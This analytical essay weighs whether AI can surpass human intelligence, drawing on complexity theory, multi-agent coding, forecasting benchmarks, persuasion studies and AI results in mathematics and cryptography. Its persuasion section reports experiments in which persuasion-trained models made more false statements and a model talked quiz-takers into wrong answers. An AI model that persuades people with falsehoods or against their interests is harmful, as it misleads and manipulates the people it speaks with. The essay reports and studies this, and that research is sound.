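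Not every problem seems to have such a shortcut. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string of symbols works in principle, but Aaronson notes that for n = 1,000 the universe would decay before the search finished. Gödel wrote that a fast general method would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. In modern terms, he was asking whether P equals NP, which means whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has proved the answer, but nearly all researchers in the field assume it is no.

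If they are right, there are problems that no person or machine can solve efficiently. Walsh counts this among the reasons to doubt runaway intelligence. But he acknowledges that the theory mostly concerns the worst cases, and that AI often uses heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work.

Good heuristics can help more than raw speed. A chess position has around 35 legal moves. A program that considers all of them and examines a million sequences can look about four moves ahead, counting both players' moves. If it can tell which two moves in each position deserve attention, it can look 20 moves ahead with the same number of sequences. Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search in this way. A better mind could be one that is better at judging where to look, which wouldn't require breaking the limits of complexity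 theory.

Defenders of the substitution view can reply that people could find the better methods too. People did find elimination, and anyone can learn it in an afternoon. This is a good reply for methods short enough to explain, but "could find" is ambiguous in the same way as "could calculate", because looking for a method means searching an enormous number of possibilities. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find.

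AI developers find a model's parameters by running a training procedure they wrote, not by working the parameters out themselves. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^24 operations. Eight billion people with pencils, each doing one operation a second, would need 24 million years. People therefore could not have found the parameters by hand, even though they invented the procedure for finding them. A defender of universality may still credit people with the result, since they also built the computers. But universality doesn't settle which methods people would have found on their own. That depends on what machines have actually discovered.

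### A human mind at a million times the speed

Speeding up a human mind can still have astonishing results. *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's example of a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster, reading a book in a few seconds and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis is plausible, since four hours would seem to it like four and a half years. Bostrom adds that it could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A fall from one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes, which is still long enough to read a paper.

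A faster mind would still have to wait for physical processes. If it ran at a million times human speed, waiting a day for a laboratory culture to grow would feel like 2,700 years. Speed would help most in mathematics and programming, where the mind could make progress without waiting for anything physical.

A faster mind might also build a better one. *Superintelligence 5* explains Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. Fast minds, large groups and better minds are directly suited to different tasks, but each might eventually create the others and so do their tasks indirectly. This seriously challenges the last premise of the substitution view. A dog will never design a better dog, however fast it thinks, but people are already designing artificial minds, and a faster researcher might finish the job sooner.

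Walsh doubts that self-improvement would continue for long. He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own intelligence, and that returns may diminish. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the total gain never exceeds twice the first one, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing returns need not put a ceiling on the total gain. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, although it needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10 and about 270 million to reach 20. A fast mind could get through many more rounds of improvement, which would matter greatly if gains followed the second series but would only bring it to the ceiling sooner if they followed the first. Nobody knows which series describes AI research. A faster researcher would also still have to wait for its experiments, because its speed doesn't make the chips they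 run on any faster.

### Many copies

A million copies of a mind are less useful than one mind running a million times faster. The fast mind could do each copy's work in turn, but the copies can't work simultaneously on steps that depend on one another. For example, ten people might find a fact on the internet only slightly sooner than one person would, while one person working at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time.

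*From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's view that collective intelligence does best on problems that people can break into parts, work on in parallel and verify independently. Verifying each part can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right a tenth of the time. If a checker can confirm every step, each takes ten attempts on average, or 200 in all. If it can check only the finished solution, all 20 steps have to be right at once, which happens on average once in 10^20 attempts, too many for any realistic number of copies of the agent.

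In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents running an earlier model had already written the first complete formal version in September 2026. The later result therefore shows that 1,000 agents can coordinate, but not that they can prove theorems beyond the reach of a smaller team.

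Software work can also be divided fairly well among many agents. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents on one project, and they wrote over a million lines of code (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Coordinating them was the hard part, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were divided into planners, workers and judges. In Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, thousands of agents worked for a week on a web browser that was almost entirely runnable, though Cursor expected flaws and did not intend it for outside use. Human teams have built better browsers, so this is an impressive example of AI substituting for human programmers rather than of a higher intelligence.

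Dividing other tasks among a team makes the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same total computing budget for each. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step constrained the next. Splitting the budget left each agent with less computing for reasoning, and the agents had to compress what they knew into short messages. Errors also spread much further when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their results. The experiment measured the effect of dividing work under a fixed budget, and a team with more computing might do better.

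Coordination becomes harder as a team grows. Among n agents, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for eight agents, 496 for 32 and almost half a million for 1,000. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on building eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and then rose. Total token use, which measures only cost, rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. Routing messages through a coordinator reduces the number of links, but in a separate comparison in the same paper, the coordinated team took longer than rival designs without using noticeably fewer tokens.

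Human science may show the same limits. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the scientific community's inability to absorb its own results. Another, who worked on the material graphene, thinks the easy discoveries had already been made, because the first experiments needed a few wires and later ones needed a delicate stack of layers. The estimate is informal, and both explanations could be partly true. Machines that share a database might absorb results better than people do, but they would still have to do the harder experiments.

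Another disadvantage of AI copies is that they tend to think alike. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that converged on one of two meaningless options without any reward for agreeing. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability. Shared blind spots would be one reason for doubt, since identical copies keep searching the same bare branches, as in METR's apple-picking comparison. Developers can mix different models or give the copies different information and instructions, but this helps only if at least one of them can then find what the others miss.

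## Is human judgement already close to the best possible?

Speed and extra copies improve a judgement only if a better one is possible. A million copies of the best possible mind would predict a coin toss no better than a child does. Several writers suspect that much of human thinking is already close to the best possible. If so, machines could be faster and cheaper than people without ever being much wiser, as proponents of the substitution view expect.

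### Intelligence without a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence isn't one quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind with different strengths. He thinks trade-offs will stop any of them from being best at everything, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

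One mind can beat another on every scale, even without a single scale of intelligence. We can't say whether a good cook is better than a good pianist, but someone who cooks and plays better than both has outdone them. So Kelly's argument depends on the trade-offs, and the general models of 2026 make those look weaker than they did.

Kelly also concedes much of the qualitative view. He expects machines to think in ways that solve scientific and business problems "our intelligence alone cannot". He would call such machines different rather than smarter, but the qualitative view is true if they can solve those problems.

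His other argument is that intelligence must be finite because everything physical is, and that we have no evidence that the limit lies above us. But a finite limit can still be very far away. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

### Chollet's conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, has a more specific reason to think the limit is close. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing changes little.

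*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, or how much it learns relative to how much it needs to see. Suppose a learner has to identify one rule out of 1,024 equally likely ones, and each example eliminates at most half of those that remain. No learner can be sure of the rule in fewer than ten examples, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 rules to one. A learner that needs 1,000 examples could therefore improve by up to 990, but one that needs twelve could improve by at most two.

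Chollet accepts that individual people's judgement is not quite the best possible. He also accepts that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these from external tools.

The programmer Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that any such bound applies only to a particular kind of problem. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that a method doing better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another. The learner that needs twelve examples does well because it knows the list of 1,024 rules. If the true rule is not on the list, the learner will never find it.

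Towell thinks evolution suited human minds to problems with a handful of interacting parts, because we can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook but still has to compare them a few at a time, and 500 variables form more than 20 million sets of three. Even with perfect notes, a person could miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. If so, human judgement is close to the best possible on some kinds of problems and far from it on others.

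Towell also granted that people led machines on Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that each require working out a rule from a few examples. People scored about 85%, and AI systems scored much less. People no longer lead. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 at 98.5% on the first version of the test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

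These scores don't refute Chollet, because his ratio takes experience into account and the models trained on far more material than anyone could read in a lifetime. But they show that the ratio may matter little in practice. A learner who needs a thousand examples ends up with the same rule as one who needs twelve, as long as it gets the thousand. A machine could therefore learn less efficiently than a person and still become more capable.

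Noah Smith suggested a year before Chollet that people might be near the maximum in some kinds of thinking but not in others. He wrote in Noahpinion that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when talking about where to get lunch. Tao's advantage in mathematics shows that most people are far from the limit there. The lack of a similar gap in deciding where to get lunch is harder to interpret, because there may be no better way to choose a restaurant, or people may all have the same weakness.

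### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Clifford Sosin, the investor who found superintelligence "incremental", argues in a passage that Noahpinion quotes that we are limited by how few facts we have about the world. We use reasoning to fill the gaps between those facts, and a smarter reasoner fills them better, but "it doesn't produce new facts". He thinks reasoning works very well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where the gaps follow regular patterns and the answers are easy to check, but that most of what matters depends on complex systems that are less regular.

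Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism". In The Technium he writes that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the answer requires experiments that nobody has done.

Both are right that some facts have to come from observation, but a better reasoner may need far fewer observations. Suppose one of 1,000 connections in a long cable is broken, and a test at any point shows whether the fault lies before or after it. Someone who tests the connections in order needs about 500 tests on average, while someone who starts in the middle and keeps halving the remaining stretch needs ten. How much better reasoning could help therefore depends on how well scientists already choose their experiments, which Sosin's argument doesn't cover.

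### Irreducible error

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn the idea of a limit into a testable prediction. They argue that people fall far short of what is possible in relatively few real-world mental tasks, such as chess. In many others, including forecasting and persuasion, they say people already perform close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains for the best possible predictor because the outcome is partly random.

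The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the expected score is

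p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't contain f, so no forecaster can change it. This is the irreducible part. The second is the avoidable part, which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the scores are:

| Forecast | Irreducible | Avoidable | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
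| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected Brier score (the squared error of the forecast) only 0.01 worse than that of a perfect forecaster, who says 0.7. Luck easily hides a difference that small. On a single question, the perfect forecaster scores 0.07 better than the other if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't. The perfect forecaster's expected lead would reach twice the typical error from chance only after about 340 independent questions of this kind.

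In some systems the irreducible part grows quickly with time. Smith gives the example of chaos, in which a tiny error in measuring the present becomes a huge error in predicting the future. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days.

But the "true" probability also depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose the 0.7 is an average over two kinds of election. In two thirds of them the candidate has a 95% chance, in the rest only 20%, and a poll in a local newspaper shows which kind this one is. A forecaster who has read the poll has an expected score of 0.085, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. A machine that reads every language may be able to avoid errors that someone who reads only English can't. The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people might be close to the limit for the information they have,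 but not for the information that exists.

A limit on one task also doesn't imply a limit on any other. The lowest Brier score any forecaster can expect is 0.25 for a coin toss and almost zero for tomorrow's sunrise. Chess involves no chance, so even the world champion had room to improve. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on chance either, so chance doesn't limit how good a mathematician can be. Even if election forecasts can't get any better than people's are today, machines might still far surpass people in mathematics.

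### ForecastBench

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident of this when the people worked in teams and used simple automated tools. They admitted that the prediction is hard to make precise, because people have minor, well-known weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are too high or too low across many questions, and it isn't clear how much to allow for these.

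The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about events that have not yet happened. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are "dataset" questions that a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The rest are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on or estimate the chances of future events.

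The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments. They answered one round of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts all the scores for question difficulty.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds found in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. The best AI systems scored 0.102, and their scores had been improving by about 0.015 a year. Extrapolating that trend, they expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

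Parity came about four months early. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and a start-up, Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. On market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named system had done before.

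The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the superforecasters' answers were two years old, and that the statistical adjustment connecting them to new questions becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily, so the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. However, a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd, which favours the humans because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member.

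### Skill or copied prices?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections have merit. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update as news arrives. Some market questions were also easy to answer from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

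The most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench normally gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their answers are due. That price is itself a forecast: if people pay 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens, the price implies about a 36% chance of the event. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 is the maximum.

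*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a copier would score on market questions in August 2026. It uses ForecastBench's newer scale, the Brier Index, which subtracts the square root of the adjusted Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
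| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The institute's test models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the price, and when they were, they did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both were demonstrably better than the price when Dominus considered them alone, which is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

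Most of the apparent AI forecasting skill on market questions therefore comes from the people who set the price. This is less clear for the leading AI systems. Cassi scored well above a system that just copies the price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecast would often be close to it.

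The market price leaves at least some room for improvement. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, the day before the American elections of November 2026, superforecasters had a better average Brier score on 16 Senate races than the prediction market Polymarket (0.086 against 0.101). One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters led under either result. They gave the winner in Iowa a 52% chance, while the market gave him 43%. The comparison included no AI, and sixteen races are far too few to measure a difference that small, especially as a national swing affects many of them at once.

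Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it at a little over 90%, and the AI at times put it below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters got a perfect score. But a forecast of 100% gets the worst possible score when it is wrong, and one success doesn't show that such confidence is wise.

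### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, on subjects from elections to petrol prices.

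For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave an event a 75% chance, the professionals gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots score about −6.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
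| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it only 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant. But with so few questions, the comparison could have missed a real lead of a few points for either side. The best individual forecasters were still human. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

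A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the team of ten. Adding forecasters helped only when those added were good.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on topical questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The autumn contest runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

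De Neufville changed his mind partly because he now thinks judgement matters less than he had believed. People often use it in place of research they have no time for. He writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer one question, and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. In these cases, the machine could avoid error that was irreducible for a busy person. But its advantage was in reading more, faster, as the substitution view predicts.

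That view also predicts the price difference. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander paid $8 and waited five minutes for an AI to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A team of human superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

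Speed might also explain why some bots make money. The founder of a forecasting start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Plenty of people can find a mispriced bet, but a machine can look for hundreds every week. The founder didn't expect to repeat that return, because his AI had already used up the easiest opportunities.

### Where the avoidable error is

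AI systems' parity on ordinary questions doesn't extend to conditional ones, which ask what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Policymakers often need such forecasts, for example to know how a change in police funding would affect crime. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems have probably improved since then but are still behind top superforecasters.

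Neither people nor machines seem close to forecasting AI progress as well as possible. Alexander writes that both have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, before the year ended. Random errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates, so repeated underestimates suggest avoidable error, though a few surprises with a shared cause could produce the same pattern.

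Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. No test shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained people, let alone teams of them, and most of the test questions were not about geopolitics. But the prediction was much safer in mid-2025, when the bots were far behind. In late 2026, a small further improvement could put them ahead.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. That is much harder than changing an opinion, which usually requires no sacrifice from the listener. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they criticise earlier tests of AI persuasion for having low stakes. Some asked people only whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

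The largest experiment on political opinions has the same limitation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations moved their opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the more persuasive versions also made more false statements. A shift of about 9 points is large for a short conversation, but participants had nothing to lose by agreeing with a chatbot, and the experiment didn't measure how well skilled people would have persuaded them.

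*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the prediction. Participants took a quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers. While they decided, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding.

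Participants chose the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for human persuaders. When the model argued for wrong answers, participants' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 when a person did. The model was therefore better than people at persuading others to make choices that cost them money, and much better models were available by 2026.

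This is weak evidence against the prediction. The participants stood to lose only a small bonus, and they followed bad advice on questions they were unsure about. Nobody persuaded them to do something they knew would hurt them. The human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than salespeople or con artists, who would be a fairer match for "trained humans". Researchers can't ethically test whether a machine could talk people out of their savings, so evidence about high-stakes persuasion may have to come from real fraud cases.

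Irreducible error is also a less useful idea for persuasion. The formula for forecasts shows that a minimum error exists even when nobody knows its value, but persuasion has no similar formula. Some people would presumably refuse whatever anyone said, but we don't know how many would give in to a better persuader than any who has lived.

### What would tell the two views apart

Parity between AI and human forecasters does not show whether human judgement is close to the best possible, because machines will catch up with people in either case. Machines will then pass them unless human forecasting is already near the limit.

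How much future systems could improve on the superforecasters depends on how much of the superforecasters' error was irreducible, which is unknown. In the January figures, their error score was about 0.085. If 0.080 of that was irreducible, a perfect forecaster would have reduced the error by only 6%. If 0.040 was irreducible, a perfect forecaster would have reduced it by more than half.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls forecasting a great test case for whether AI can go far beyond human ability. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, there may be something special about the human level. If it far surpasses them, he expects the same to happen with other skills. He thinks the answer will be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later. But because the limit differs from task to task, a plateau in forecasting would be weaker evidence about other skills than he suggests.

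The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old human baseline, but no results had appeared by early December. A good test would also hide market prices from both the humans and the AI, so that neither could match the market by copying it, and would need many hundreds of questions to detect a difference of around 0.01.

An AI could clearly win such a test through speed alone. To separate speed from quality, the human team would need the same documents as the machine, with translations, and as much time as it wanted. If the people then caught up, the machine would only have been doing human work faster. If they still lost by a wide margin, that would be evidence that the machine had better judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about how close people are to the limit. If several generations of models kept improving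 at other tasks but stayed level with the human team, even with better information, the limit would probably be real.

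## Has AI done things that people could not do?

Mathematics is a better test of superhuman ability than forecasting, because luck doesn't obscure the results. If a famous problem has stayed open for decades, people have tried and failed to solve it. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous.

A solution doesn't by itself show that a machine can do what people can't. Perhaps few people had tried, or the machine ran a human method on more chips. Three questions help to tell the cases apart:

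1. Had able people tried for a long time and failed?
2. Did the machine use a new idea, or a known method on a larger scale?
3. Can people understand the result now that they have it?

If AI only does human tasks faster and cheaper, it should succeed mostly by extending known methods, and experts should be able to follow the results. If it can exceed human intelligence, some of its solutions should depend on ideas that generations of experts missed and still find hard to grasp.

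### Chess and Go

Games provided the earliest clear cases. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, a known method applied on an enormous scale. By contrast, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, played a move that people did not expect when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

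Its successor AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, so it can't have copied its ideas from people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn those ideas. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of plan, and kept those that were more typical of its games than of human games and that a weaker program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few players and no comparison group, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it seems that at least some of AlphaZero's ideas were new to the best players and that they could learn them.

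Nobody has learned to play chess or Go well enough to beat the machines. AI has therefore surpassed what people achieved over centuries of play, but these games are very narrow tasks.

### Elliptic-curve records

An elliptic curve is a curve defined by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. If two points on the curve have coordinates that are fractions, a line through them usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. The curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Curves of high rank are very hard to find.

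In 2024 the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in 18 years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set a rank of 30 as a challenge for AI, in the hope that a solution would need "a useful new idea". Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic, reached 30 and then, in August 2026, 31. People had spent years on the search, and Claude beat their record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

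The new idea wasn't necessary. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, covered the contest in November under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Elkies had regained the record in October, when he, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found a curve of rank at least 32. A mathematician posting on Mastodon described it as the only known example (theHigherGeometer, 2026). The record page *Rank ≥ 32* lists the curve's 32 points, so anyone with a computer can check that they satisfy the equation and are independent.

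This is what the substitution view predicts. Able people had tried for a long time but had also succeeded several times, and the machine sped up a method that one of them had invented. The case is also a reason to be cautious when predicting what a problem requires, since Epoch AI had reasonably thought that rank 30 would take originality when in fact it took a better search.

### The origin of the curve seeds

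Elliptic curves also protect much of the internet's traffic. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of curves for digital signatures. Each came from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen the seeds to give the curves a secret weakness.

The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence that he later forgot. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People therefore searched for sentences that would produce the seeds. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the actual method in less than half an hour. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock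 and taken 20 bytes at a time until one set produced a valid curve.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He rewrote the procedure himself to check it, and gives the details in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). The seed of the most popular curve, for example, is the 1,842nd that the generator produces when it starts from a particular second in August 1997. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and one modern computer can easily try a few thousand seeds for each, so anyone who had suspected that the generator started from the clock time could have found the answer.

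The small number of starting times also makes a backdoor implausible. Valsorda assumes the NSA could choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds. That gives about a billion (2^30) possibilities. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness needed 2^70.

Here the human effort was real but small, the method was simple, and everyone in the field can understand the result. People lacked the right guess. A machine that tested many dull guesses quickly would have found the same answer, so finding it may not show better judgement about where to look. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with the solution. One of them, Steve Weis, had earlier investigated the joke-sentence story.

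AI's other results in cryptography are harder to assess. In November, Anthropic published an attack on one kind of encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Quanta Magazine notes that the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms, and that the encryption it breaks is not in wide use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their models had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies are withholding the methods, so outsiders can't yet tell whether these attacks contain new ideas.

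### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. The table shows how much the work grows when n doubles.

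| Method or bound | Exponent | Growth in work |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 8 times |
| Volker Strassen's method, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known method in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| Exact answer, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a proof that no method can do better. The exponent itself has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the best possible exponent was 2, though he saw no strong argument for it. He was more surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving that P is not equal to NP.

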